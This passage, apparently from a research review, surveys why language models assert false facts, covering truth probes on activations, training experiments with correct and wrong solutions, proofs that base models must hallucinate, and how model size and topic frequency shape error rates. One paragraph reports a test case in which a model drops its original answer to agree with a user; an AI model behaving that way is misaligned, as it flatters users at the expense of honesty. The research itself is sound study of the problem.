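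Cheang and colleagues found that classifiers trained on Llama's activations detected unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, but errors based on learned associations with an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.69. When the probability of the answer was used to detect errors instead, the AUROC fell from 0.86 for unassociated errors to 0.49 for association-based ones, which is no better than guessing. The classifier result is a problem for using activations to find false knowledge, because a false fact that a model has learned should look more like an association-based error than an unassociated one.

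The wording of a statement also affects how well classifiers can judge its truth from a model's internal activations. Haller and colleagues added typos, changed the word order and translated statements into French and Spanish. AUROC fell even when they trained new classifiers on the altered statements, so the drop wasn't simply due to unfamiliar input. For typos and unusual word order, AUROC fell roughly in line with the rise in perplexity. Translation lowered AUROC without raising perplexity much.

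Classifiers trained on factual statements also have trouble with other kinds of falsehood. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers trained on ordinary true and false statements on cases where a model dropped its original answer to agree with a user. The classifiers detected this with an AUROC of only 0.62 in the instruction-tuned version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 0.74 in the base version. A classifier trained on all the kinds of falsehood together did well on each, so the activations contain a shared signal that training on facts alone doesn't reliably find.

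Most classifiers also have to label every statement true or false, even statements about invented places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, included such statements and trained classifiers with a third option, "neither". Across 16 models, they found a signal for this option that was distinct from those for true and false. Two-way classifiers can have the same problem with real places. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that never came across Bissau in training has no basis for rejecting the statement, and a low score wouldn't show that the model had learned where Bissau is.

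## Training experiments and theory on why false statements score high

A model that has learned nothing about Bissau still assigns probabilities to the countries that could complete a sentence about it, and it may give a false one the highest probability. The evidence about why this happens is uneven. Researchers have studied the influence of common words mostly by observing models that were already trained. They have run training experiments on the effect of falsehoods in the training text, and they have proved a lower bound on the errors that come from rare facts.

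### Common words

When Schott and colleagues prompted LLaMA with "Cape Monaco is a part of the continent of", it ranked "Europe" above the correct answer, "Antarctica". Bayes' rule shows how a common word can outweigh the right one. For two possible objects,

$$\frac{P(o_1\mid s,r)}{P(o_2\mid s,r)}=\frac{P(o_1\mid r)}{P(o_2\mid r)}\times\frac{P(s\mid o_1,r)}{P(s\mid o_2,r)}$$

If sentences about continents end in "Europe" 20 times as often as in "Antarctica" (an invented figure), the model will place Cape Monaco, which is in Antarctica, in Europe unless it has learned something about the cape that favours Antarctica by more than 20 to 1. It may have learned little about such an obscure cape beyond its name, which suggests Europe because Monaco is there. Schott and colleagues add that the cape's Wikipedia page mentions many European people and places.

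Across all 20 languages, LLaMA-33B got 80.65% of the items about places in Antarctica right, its lowest score for any continent, compared with 93.31% for Asia. A frequency effect could explain this, but places in Antarctica are also obscure, so the model may have learned less about them. Schott and colleagues describe their approach as associative and leave the search for a causal link to later work.

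Dong and colleagues observed something similar in T5. For "Alice Hollister is a [gap] by profession", T5's top guess was "lawyer", although she was a film actress. For "Le Matin, an [gap]-language work", it was "English", with "French" in second place. They report that T5's wrong guesses are usually frequent words like these. However, neither example isolates frequency. The word "an" fits "English" but not "French", and "lawyer" is a more natural ending for "by profession" than "film actress". (The next section looks at how the frequency of a topic combines with model size.)

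Separating frequency from such accidents requires control over the training text.

### Right and wrong answers in the same training text

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on math problems. Each of the 5,000 problems appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one, so correct and wrong solutions were equally frequent. In some training sets, the errors were random. In others, one false rule produced the wrong answers to all problems of the same type. For example, the correct answer to 3(2x + 5) − 4x is 2x + 15. A random error might give 2x + 11, while the false rule a(b + c) = ab + c always gives 2x + 5.

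A comparison between the correct answer and one wrong answer is unfair when the error can take several forms. If there are ten equally likely wrong answers, a model that merely reproduces the frequencies in its training text gives the correct answer a probability of 0.50 and each wrong one 0.05. The correct answer then wins every comparison, although the model gives half of its probability to errors. Krestnikov therefore adds up all the wrong answers that the error generator could have produced:

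$$\text{share}=\frac{p}{p+q_1+q_2+\dots+q_n}$$

Here *p* is the probability of the correct answer, and each *q* is the probability of one of the *n* wrong answers. A model that reproduces frequencies scores 50% on this measure, however many forms the error can take. These are the results for the four main models:

| Parameters | Random errors: correct answer beats the one in the text | Random errors: share | Consistent errors: share |
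|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

With random errors, the largest model assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct answers, 9 points more than their frequency. In the one-to-one comparison, the same model scored 37 points above chance, a margin about four times as large.

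Small models give some probability even to wrong answers that never occurred in training, so the smaller models' low shares don't mean that they preferred the errors. In a related test with no errors in the training text, a model with 3.5 million parameters gave correct answers only 64.1% of the probability, while the model with 86 million gave them 99.7%.

When the error was consistent, no model in the table favoured the truth. The shares were slightly below 50% because the false answers were a little shorter, and shorter text tends to get more probability. For answers of equal length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%. Krestnikov repeated the comparison on models of a different design, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. The correct share was 54.5% to 56.8% with random errors and 49.3% to 50.7% with consistent ones.

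Krestnikov made the consistent error more common than the correct solution, and the smallest model then preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions were false and in 90% when 80% were false. This is experimental evidence that the frequency of a false claim matters, but it does not test the effect of how common a word like "Europe" is in general.

The type of error also affected the answers the models generated. Under greedy decoding, the 86-million-parameter model solved 52.8% of the test problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with consistent ones. This difference could arise without any preference for truth. Random errors spread the probability of false answers over many alternatives, so the correct answer can rank first without gaining any probability.

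### The cost of learning an error

Krestnikov designed these experiments around the idea that training resembles compression. Storing a token to which the model gives probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, so a model that predicts text well could also compress it well. Correct algebra takes few bits to store because one rule covers every problem of a type. Random errors take more because each wrong answer must be recorded separately. With 12 possible wrong answers per problem, about the average here, this takes up to 3.6 bits per problem, or some 18,000 bits for 5,000 problems. A consistent false rule doesn't need these extra bits. The model can learn it once, like the true rule, and then predict every answer that follows from it, so prediction alone does not favour the truth.

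The results with consistent errors fit this idea, but two direct tests did not support it. In one, each error followed one of several false rules, chosen at random. The smallest model's success in one-to-one comparisons rose from 47% with one false rule to 79% with two, and the first version of the paper presented this as its main evidence for compression. But the correct share barely changed (47.9% and 47.8%). The model had only split its false probability between two answers, and Krestnikov withdrew the claim.

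The other test made a single false rule harder to store by adding a table of up to 64 numbers to memorise. If difficulty of storage mattered, the preference for truth should have grown with the table. At 86 million parameters, it instead fell, with the model favouring the truth 55.6% of the time with one number and 51.3% with 64. The one-number result is also an exception to the main finding, because the model slightly favoured the truth even though the false rule was a simple, consistent error. The rule corrupted only one step of each solution, but Krestnikov could not establish whether that explained the exception.

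Making the wrong answers predictable had a clearer effect. In the larger models, the correct share fell to 43–45% when a visible digit in the problem determined which wrong answer appeared. But when the correct answer was compared directly with that wrong answer, it still received about 65% of the probability in most of these models. Their confidence in the correct answers may have fallen without shifting towards the false ones.

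### The same test on Wikipedia text

For a test on real text, Krestnikov took 20,000 paragraphs from English Wikipedia and replaced their names, dates and numbers. One method used random substitutes of the same type. The other used a fixed mapping, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Krestnikov trained models on equal amounts of original and altered text, then tested them on the original and altered versions of 2,000 new paragraphs.

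Under the fixed mapping, the models preferred the original in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, compared with 50% for a neutral model. They showed no preference for the truth, but the small shortfall is weak evidence that they preferred falsehood, because only 1% of the pairs had equal length. A fixed mapping can also turn one true statement into another, as when the substitutions above change "Paris is the capital of France" to "Tokyo is the capital of Japan".

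Under random substitution, the models preferred the original in 69.5% to 71.5% of pairs. Krestnikov draws no conclusion from this figure, although it looks like a preference for truth. A typical paragraph had eight items to replace, each with many possible substitutes, so there are too many altered versions to list them all and calculate a share, and each version is very improbable. A model that only reproduced frequencies would therefore prefer the original almost every time, which puts the neutral score close to 100%.

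The results of these experiments may apply more to rules than to individual facts. A correct rule of algebra predicts thousands of answers, but no such rule predicts a person's birthday, so a true birthday is no easier to learn than a false one that appears equally often.

### False statements that occur together

The preceding text can also make a false statement more probable. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that false statements tend to occur near other false statements, and true ones near true ones. A model that detects one false statement could then predict the following text better by assigning a higher probability to another.

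Their evidence from real text comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. Only 2.09% of the event mentions were labelled false, but two mentions from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as chance would predict (0.09% compared with 0.044%). This supports the hypothesis only weakly, because labels of this kind record whether the article presents an event as having happened. "The minister did not resign" contains a "false" event even if the sentence is true. The figures may therefore show that denials cluster, rather than false claims.

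The experiment used an artificial language in which each text has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute. An example would be "capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that ignores the first pair has to give the last correct attribute a probability of about ρ every time. A model that checks the first pair can be almost certain of the correct attribute after a true pair and spread its probability evenly after a false one. When there are many possible attributes, checking saves

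$$H(\rho)=-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits per text. The saving is 1 bit if half of the texts are true, but only 0.08 bits if 99% are.

Even 0.08 bits was enough for a single-layer transformer to learn the check. Within 1,000 batches of training texts, it had memorised the correct attributes and gave them a probability near 1 even after a false pair. It did not start to lower that probability until about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, a linear classifier could first separate true texts from false ones using the model's activations.

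The check works by cancellation. The model combines the attribute it has memorised for the first subject with the attribute it receives. If the two match, they partly cancel, leaving smaller activations. A normalisation step then scales all activations to the same overall size, which magnifies the prediction for the second subject. If they don't match, less cancels and the prediction is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, in a simplified network with this structure, the correct second attribute scores higher than every other after a true pair but only ties for first place after a false one. A false statement in that network therefore doesn't favour any particular wrong attribute.

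Llama-3-8B showed an effect in the same direction when it had to complete sentences about which language a person speaks. The correct answer was 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting the model's activations towards the average for true statements tended to raise that probability again, even after false sentences. The test shows that false context affects a real model's answers, but not that the model learned this from false statements clustered together in its training text. Ravfogel and colleagues regard clustering as one possible cause, probably among several.

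### A lower limit on the errors of base models

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a base model must produce some errors even if its training text contains none. Their proof relates generating text to the easier task of telling valid statements from errors.

Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible errors. The test for the easier task takes half of its statements from the training text, all of them valid, and picks the other half at random from *E*. A statement counts as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. If *c* is the share of test statements that the model misclassifies, the rate at which it writes errors satisfies

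$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\;2c-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here δ measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their share of the training distribution.

The proof starts from 2*c*, which equals the share of errors that the model accepts plus the share of training text that it rejects, because each half of the test has equal weight. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the model's total probability of writing an accepted error is at least the share of errors it accepts. The share of training text that it rejects is within δ of the total probability it gives to rejected statements. Valid statements account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that probability, since there are at most |*V*| of them, each with a probability of 1/|*E*| or less, and rejected errors account for the rest. Adding the probabilities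 of accepted and rejected errors gives the inequality.

For a birthday question, Kalai and colleagues count two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so the middle term is 2/364, or about 0.5%. If a model misclassifies 12% of the test statements and δ is 1%, at least 22% of its answers must be wrong.

### Facts that appear once

The inequality is useful only if *c* is known, and Kalai and colleagues derive a more concrete limit for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. It develops an earlier result by Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Let *N* be the number of training examples and *s* the share of them whose question appears exactly once with an answer. With a probability of at least 99%,

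$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\;s-\frac{2}{|E|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

where |*E*| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

The share *s* matters because of an estimate by Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthdays in a sample belong to people who appear only once, then about 20% of further examples would concern people who haven't appeared at all. A calibrated model has to name dates for these unseen people about as often as real text does, but it can only guess, and 364 out of 365 guesses are wrong. The errors therefore fall mainly on facts missing from the training text, while the model may have memorised those that appear once.

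Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, base models can be expected to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The full formula gives lower figures. With 100 million training examples, the two correction terms take off 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, leaving 18.0% before subtracting δ. With one million examples the lower bound is 7.7%, and with 10,000 it is negative and therefore uninformative. The 20% is also a share of training examples, not people. In the 100 million example case, if the other 80 million examples covered eight million people ten times each, 71% of the people would appear only once.

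The theorem concerns how often a model asserts false facts, not whether it prefers them to true ones. For a person missing from the training text, an ideal model would give all 365 possible birthdays the same probability. Almost every birthday it named would be false, but it would not prefer any particular false date to the true one. The theorem also assumes the model samples answers according to its own probabilities. If real text answered "I don't know" in 10% of such cases, each date would have a probability of only about 0.25%, and greedy decoding, which picks the most probable output, would write "I don't know" every time.

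### Assumptions and objections

Kalai and colleagues argue that errors are inevitable only for base models. They accept that a program can easily avoid errors by answering "I don't know" to everything, or by copying sentences from an error-free training text. But a program that always declines has a large δ because its output doesn't resemble real text, and they argue that ordinary pretraining keeps δ small. If δ were not zero, multiplying the probabilities of all accepted statements by some constant would improve the model's predictions, and training adjusts the model to improve its predictions. This argument assumes that the model can make such an adjustment and that training has gone far enough to find it. As evidence, they cite the base version of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

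The theorem on arbitrary facts also assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each question has one correct answer that can be written in only one way, and that the test questions come from the same distribution as the training questions. Kalai and colleagues say that relaxing these assumptions would probably raise the error rate, so the limit would still apply. However, relaxing the assumption that facts follow no pattern can lower the error rate. A model can guess some facts from names alone, as BERT seems to have done with Jean Marais's native language.

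Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examine the assumptions of Kalai and Vempala's earlier version. That version defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training text could produce. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true sentence that Wikipedia doesn't contain would count as a hallucination. It also treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be facts. Under a basic set of assumptions, its lower limit on errors drops to zero once the training text is large enough, so more data might eliminate errors.

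Das and Srivastava close this gap. They prove that, in this framework, any model that produces statements outside its training data will very probably produce some false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. Poor calibration therefore helps avoid errors only to the extent that it makes the model repeat statements from its training data.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by training very simple models on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They varied how often the records repeated. As the share of records that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records in the models' output rose from about 0% to about 50%. At the upper end, this is compatible with the theorem only if miscalibration accounts for most of the difference between the two shares, and they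 found that miscalibration also rose. They treat the theorem as a qualitative guide because the strength of the relationship varied between models and datasets.

Some of the false records had a simpler cause. These models predicted each item from the previous one alone, so the predicted year depended only on the film's genre and could be wrong even if the film's record had appeared many times.

Miao and Kearns also deliberately made models less calibrated by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. In tests that included larger language models further trained on short biographies, this cut false output by up to 40% without reducing accuracy. The result agrees with the theorem's prediction that a model can make fewer errors if its probabilities no longer match those of the text. It also suggests that removing every duplicate from a training set, a common practice, may increase the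 number of false statements a model writes.

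## Model size and the rate of false facts

Larger models get fewer facts wrong on most tests. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from size, because developers usually train larger models on more text. Size also reduces some kinds of error more than others, and in one early test larger models repeated popular misconceptions more often than smaller ones.

### T5-base and T5-large

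In their 2022 study, Dong and colleagues tested T5-large as well as T5-base. T5-large has 770 million parameters, three and a half times as many. The gap and the ratio in this table follow from the published perplexities:

| Measure | Base, 100 facts | Large, 100 facts | Base, 1,000 facts | Large, 1,000 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False rate (relation changed) | 48.10% | 46.20% | 51.34% | 45.04% |
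| Perplexity, true entity | 87.21 | 34.36 | 90.61 | 31.44 |
| Perplexity, false entity | 219.18 | 116.38 | 208.90 | 93.77 |
| Perplexity gap | 131.97 | 82.02 | 118.29 | 62.33 |
| False ÷ true perplexity | 2.5 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Exact match | 0.63% | 2.53% | 0.94% | 2.48% |

On 100 facts, T5-base failed 76 of the 158 items and T5-large failed 73, a difference too small to tell the models apart. On 1,000 facts, T5-base failed 766 of 1,492 items and T5-large failed 672 (45.04%). That difference is probably more than chance, even if different wordings of a fact tend to succeed or fail together. But T5-large's failure rate is not far below the 50% that a model might fail if it ignored the relation.

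T5-large had a lower perplexity on both the true and the false entities. On 100 facts, the average probability per token rose from about 1.1% to 2.9% for the true entities and from 0.5% to 0.9% for the false ones. Both can rise because the model spreads probability over its whole vocabulary, not just these two entities. A model that has learned that a place should follow "Obama is native to" will give more probability to both "Hawaii" and "Texas", and less to words that don't fit. If it has also learned something about Obama, the probability of "Hawaii" will rise by a larger factor than that of "Texas".

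T5-large separated true from false entities better when measured by the ratio of their perplexities, even though the difference between the perplexities shrank. When both perplexities fall by more than half, the difference between them usually falls too. The ratio is therefore better for comparing models of different sizes. But it doesn't measure factual knowledge alone, because a larger model may also have learned more accurately which names are common.

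T5-large lost its advantage after Dong and colleagues taught both models the 1,000 tested facts. Its false rate was then 20.84%, compared with 18.30% for T5-base, even though they had added twice as many new parameters to T5-large.

### More parameters or more text

Three tests from 2023 covered a wider range of model sizes. A model passes the Schott test if it prefers the true object to the false ones on average. It passes FACTOR if it ranks a true sentence above three altered copies, and it passes KaRR if its score for a fact is above 22.

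| Test | Model | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schott, English facts | LLaMA-7B | 85.5% | 14.5% |
| | LLaMA-13B | 86.7% | 13.3% |
| | LLaMA-33B | 89.4% | 10.6% |
| | LLaMA-65B | 89.6% | 10.4% |
| | OPT-30B | 82.1% | 17.9% |
| FACTOR, Wikipedia | OPT-2.7B | 46.6% | 53.4% |
| | OPT-66B | 57.7% | 42.3% |
| | GPT-J-6B | 53.5% | 46.5% |
| | GPT-NeoX-20B | 58.0% | 42.0% |
| FACTOR, news | OPT-66B | 68.1% | 31.9% |
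| FACTOR, expert answers | OPT-30B | 55.9% | 44.1% |
| KaRR | LLaMA-7B | 12.4% | 87.6% |
| | LLaMA-13B | 13.9% | 86.1% |
| | LLaMA-65B | 14.6% | 85.4% |
| | OPT-175B | 23.1% | 76.9% |

Larger models did better within each family, but the choice of test affected the results far more than size did. LLaMA-65B failed on 10.4% of the facts in one test and 85.4% in another.

In the LLaMA results on the Schott test, the effect of model size is hard to separate from the effect of the amount of training text. Meta trained the 7B and 13B models on 1 trillion tokens and the 33B and 65B models on 1.4 trillion. The false rate fell by 1.1 percentage points from 7B to 13B, and by 0.2 points from 33B to 65B, which is within the margin of error. The largest fall, 2.7 points, came between 13B and 33B. Schott and colleagues point out that the amount of training text also increased between these two models,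 but this is also the largest proportional increase in size, so either could be the cause.

Comparisons between model families show more clearly that size alone doesn't determine the false rate. OPT-30B has more than four times as many parameters as LLaMA-7B but failed on more facts. Its developers trained it on only 180 billion tokens, less than a fifth as many as LLaMA-7B. Training on more text doesn't always lower the false rate either. Falcon-7B still failed on 18.7% of the facts after training on 1.5 trillion tokens. The six models in the test with about 7 billion parameters had false rates from 14.5% to 31.2%, a much wider range than that of the four LLaMA sizes.

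Subject matter also affects scores. On FACTOR's Wikipedia items, GPT-NeoX-20B did as well as OPT-66B with less than a third of the parameters, but the OPT family led on news. Muhlgay and colleagues suggest that the two families' training text suited them to different subjects. OPT-30B scored best on expert answers, ahead of the larger OPT-66B, although that test has only 236 items.

Across model families, larger models don't always score higher on KaRR. GPT-Neo, with 2.65 billion parameters, scored 13.4%, ahead of LLaMA-7B. The original GPT, with 120 million, scored 9.6%, ahead of Falcon-7B at 8.0%. These comparisons are weak evidence because KaRR's pass mark may not suit every model.

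To see which facts larger OPT models gained, Dong and colleagues also tested OPT-2.7B and OPT-175B on the 100 relations where OPT-350M scored highest and the 100 where it scored lowest. The larger models improved on relations where OPT-350M already did well and passed the test on a wider range of relations. Some improvement on the lowest-scoring relations was to be expected, since a few of OPT-350M's scores would have been low by chance.

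### Models trained on the same text

The cleanest way to isolate size is to train several models on identical text. *Neurograf v1* (2026), a report on a family of Romanian language models, does this with five base models of 160 million to 6 billion parameters. All five saw the same stream of 131 billion tokens. Four of them had these final scores on a quiz named WWTBM:

| Parameters | Right | Wrong |
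|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 35.9% | 64.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 51.6% | 48.4% |
| 3.2 billion | 61.4% | 38.6% |
| 6 billion | 65.0% | 35.0% |

Accuracy rose by about 19.6 percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size. The smallest model reached 34% to 38% fairly early in training and stayed in that range, so most of the training text did not improve its score. This suggests that a small model can run out of capacity to store new facts, although the result covers only one model family, one quiz and a limited range of sizes.

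*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) explains why size should limit factual knowledge. A program can work out a sum from a general rule, but it has to store the year a museum opened. If the year could be any between 1500 and 2025, storing it takes about 9 bits. Earlier experiments put a model's capacity at roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters could store at most about 220 million such years, with no parameters left for grammar or the museums' names.

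Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, asking for facts such as when an institution was founded or what a computer scientist works on. Across 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the logarithm of parameter count explained 91% of the variation in accuracy. Newer models did not score significantly higher than older ones of the same size. On reasoning tests, by contrast, small models have caught up with much larger ones from a few years earlier.

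The 93 models include mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks but use only a few of them for each token. Among these models, the total number of parameters explained 67% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 41% for the number of parameters used per token. Sub-networks that are unused for one question may hold facts needed for others, which could explain the difference.

Li's method of choosing questions may have made the relationship between model size and score look more consistent than it is. Li dropped any question that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right, which removes some of the evidence that size doesn't matter. The scores also count only correct answers, so declining to answer scores the same as answering incorrectly. The scores therefore show that larger models recall more facts, but not that they make fewer false assertions.

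### Scholarly references

*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) combined model size and topic frequency in one formula. The researchers asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from "Health" to "School dropout prevention in rural areas". The models produced 8,913 references, and a program named SourceVerify checked them against databases such as OpenAlex and Google Scholar.

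The program compares five fields, weighting title and identifier at 0.25 each, authors at 0.20, and year and venue at 0.15 each. A match scores +1, a contradiction −1 and an unconfirmed field 0, and the program leaves missing fields out of the weighted average. A reference with the right title, authors and year, an unconfirmed venue and no identifier scores (0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15)/0.75 = 0.80. With the wrong year, it scores (0.25 + 0.20 − 0.15)/0.75 = 0.40. The researchers multiplied this score by a rating of the reference's relevance to the topic to get a quality score from 0 to 1.

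They fitted their formula to the 16 dense models in the study, which use all of their parameters for every token and have between 1 and 405 billion of them:

$$\text{quality}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=1.48\log_{10}P+0.46\log_{10}S-5.19$$

*S* is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, which stands in for how often the topic appears in the training text. *P* is the number of parameters. The paper doesn't give the unit of *P*, but the formula matches the published scores if *P* is in billions.

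OpenAlex lists 13,463 works on malaria prevention. For a model with 70 billion parameters,

$$z=1.48\times1.845+0.46\times4.129-5.19=-0.56$$

and the predicted quality is 0.36. The same calculation for other topics and sizes gives:

| Topic | Works | 8 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 8,504,910 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Malaria prevention | 13,463 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
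| Biometric voter registration | 171 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.42 |

According to the formula, a model with 70 billion parameters does about as well on malaria prevention as one with 8 billion does on "Health", a topic with more than 600 times as many works. A tenfold increase in size raises *z* by 1.48, while a tenfold increase in the number of works raises it by only 0.46, so matching a tenfold increase in size would take about 1,650 times as many works. Repeating a fact could still matter, because a topic with more works also has more different facts to learn, and *S* can't separate the number of facts from how often each is repeated.

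Size and topic together explain 60% of the variation in the 384 scores (16 models times 24 topics). Size alone explains 42.1%, and topic adds 17.8%. Smith and colleagues also report that size explains 74% to 94% of the variation within individual model families, but those fits use each model's average over all topics, and some include only three models. Size explains 79% of the variation in the averages of all 16 models, so fitting each family separately isn't clearly better.

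Much of the remaining variation comes from differences in training. Llama 3.1 8B had an average quality of 0.322, compared with 0.054 for Qwen3 8B. A fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.703 and the base model scored 0.638, although both have the same size and pretraining.

The share of references that the program couldn't verify is closer to a rate of false assertion. It was 42% for Llama 3.1 8B, 18% for the 70B model and 13% for the 405B base model. When human reviewers checked a sample of unverified references, 97% turned out not to be real. (Smith co-founded the company behind SourceVerify, so the other researchers carried out this check.)

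The smallest models mostly filled in a reference template. Llama 3.2 1B produced 215 references, and the program could verify 22 of them. Eight of its nine references on political science were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Larger models recalled papers that were less famous. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for those that the 405B base model recalled correctly.

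Even the largest models did much worse on rare topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on school dropout prevention in rural areas, a topic with only 32 works. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the rarer topic, though the paper's rounded coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are far beyond the range of the data, which ends at 405 billion.

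References are an imperfect stand-in for facts in general. Each one combines several facts, and a model can list only the most famous papers. The prompt asked for ten references and no commentary, which made models less likely to say that they could recall fewer. All the topics were in English, and scholarly papers may be more common in training text than other sources of facts. The study is also observational, and only an experiment that varied the training text could show that higher topic frequency causes better recall.

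### The right subject with the wrong details

Size may help a model recognise a subject more than it helps it get the details right. In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked 25 models for short overviews of random people, places and things from Wikidata, along with three particular facts about each, such as Robin Williams's occupation, place of birth and children.

A program first compared the answer with a description of the subject, and if the two were too different, it counted the answer as being about the wrong subject. Otherwise, it checked the three facts. The rate of wrong subjects fell from 54.75% for models with 8 to 32 billion parameters to 11.91% for the larger proprietary ones. Robertson and colleagues describe the fall in wrong details as more modest, at about 24.59%. Their results for individual models show that this figure is in percentage points, from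 about 51.5% to 27.0%, so the rate fell by almost half.

The companies don't disclose the sizes of the proprietary models, but the Llama models show a similar pattern:

| Model | Declined | Wrong subject | Wrong details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.2% | 43.6% | 52.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.4% | 27.1% | 31.1% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 37.9% | 10.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3.3% | 55.0% | 48.4% |

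The rate of wrong subjects excludes questions that a model declined to answer, which lowers the rate for Llama-3.1-405B because it probably declined many of the hardest ones. Qwen2.5-72B got the subject wrong more often than the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, which declined nearly a third of the questions.

The test probably understates how much size helps with details, because the program checks details only for subjects that a model has recognised. A small model mostly recognises famous subjects, whose details are easier, while a large model also has to supply details about obscure ones. The program's check of whether a model recognised a subject agreed with human judges only 79% of the time.

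Li reports that in May 2024, GPT-4o recognised Hackergame, a computer security contest at a Chinese university, but made up the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real challenges.

### Popular misconceptions

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) provide the best-known evidence that larger models are not always more truthful. Their test, *TruthfulQA*, has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a superstition, myth or other false belief. They tested GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-Neo/J and a model based on T5, and the largest model in a family was generally the least truthful. For example, the largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller.

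When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest of four GPT-3 models tested, with 350 million parameters, answered only that you smash a mirror. The model with 6.7 billion parameters wrote that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces, and the one with 175 billion predicted seven years of bad luck.

Lin and colleagues call an answer like the last one an imitative falsehood, a false statement that is probable because people often write it. A model that learns its training text better will also learn the superstition better. By contrast, a larger model is more likely to get a birthday right, because the true date is usually the most common one in the text. Similarly, in Krestnikov's training experiments, larger models came to favour the truth over random errors but not over a consistent false rule that was equally common.

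Part of the effect comes from the scoring, which counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false. "No comment" is therefore truthful, and so is the smallest model's remark about the mirror. Larger models gave more informative answers, so they had more opportunities to be wrong. The best result came from GPT-3 175B with a prompt that encouraged helpful answers. Its answers were truthful 58% of the time, but both truthful and informative only 21% of the time. A human participant scored 94% and 87% on the same measures.

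A second version of the test measures preference, and uninformative answers can't explain its results. The score is the total probability a model assigns to several true answers, divided by the total for the true and false answers together. GPT-Neo/J with 6 billion parameters scored 12% lower than the model with 125 million, and no model did significantly better than guessing.

The choice of questions also put the largest GPT-3 model at a disadvantage. Lin and colleagues tested their early questions on it and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They wrote the other 380 using what they had learned, but without testing them. The filter can't directly explain why larger GPT-Neo/J models also did worse, though models trained on similar text may share weaknesses. Larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions with the same sentence structure, so the form of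 the questions probably wasn't the main problem.

Models released soon afterwards, including DeepMind's Gopher and OpenAI's InstructGPT and WebGPT, did better on the test but still scored well below humans. Lin and colleagues credit the improvement to new methods these models introduced, so it doesn't show the effect of size alone. The 2021 result is best read as a finding about early models and popular misconceptions. It doesn't conflict with the tests above, because most of their questions concern facts that few people have false beliefs about.

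### Errors later in a long answer

A recent study raises a different concern. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that mistakes snowball faster in larger models, meaning that one false claim makes another more likely. The study had instruction-tuned models from three families write long answers, and a Claude model with web search checked each claim. These are the results for the Qwen3 models on a set of 401 general topics:

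| Parameters | False at the start | Relative rise by the end | False at the end (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 13.9% | 72% |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 48.5% | 57% |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49% |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 96.6% | 42% |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34% |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% |

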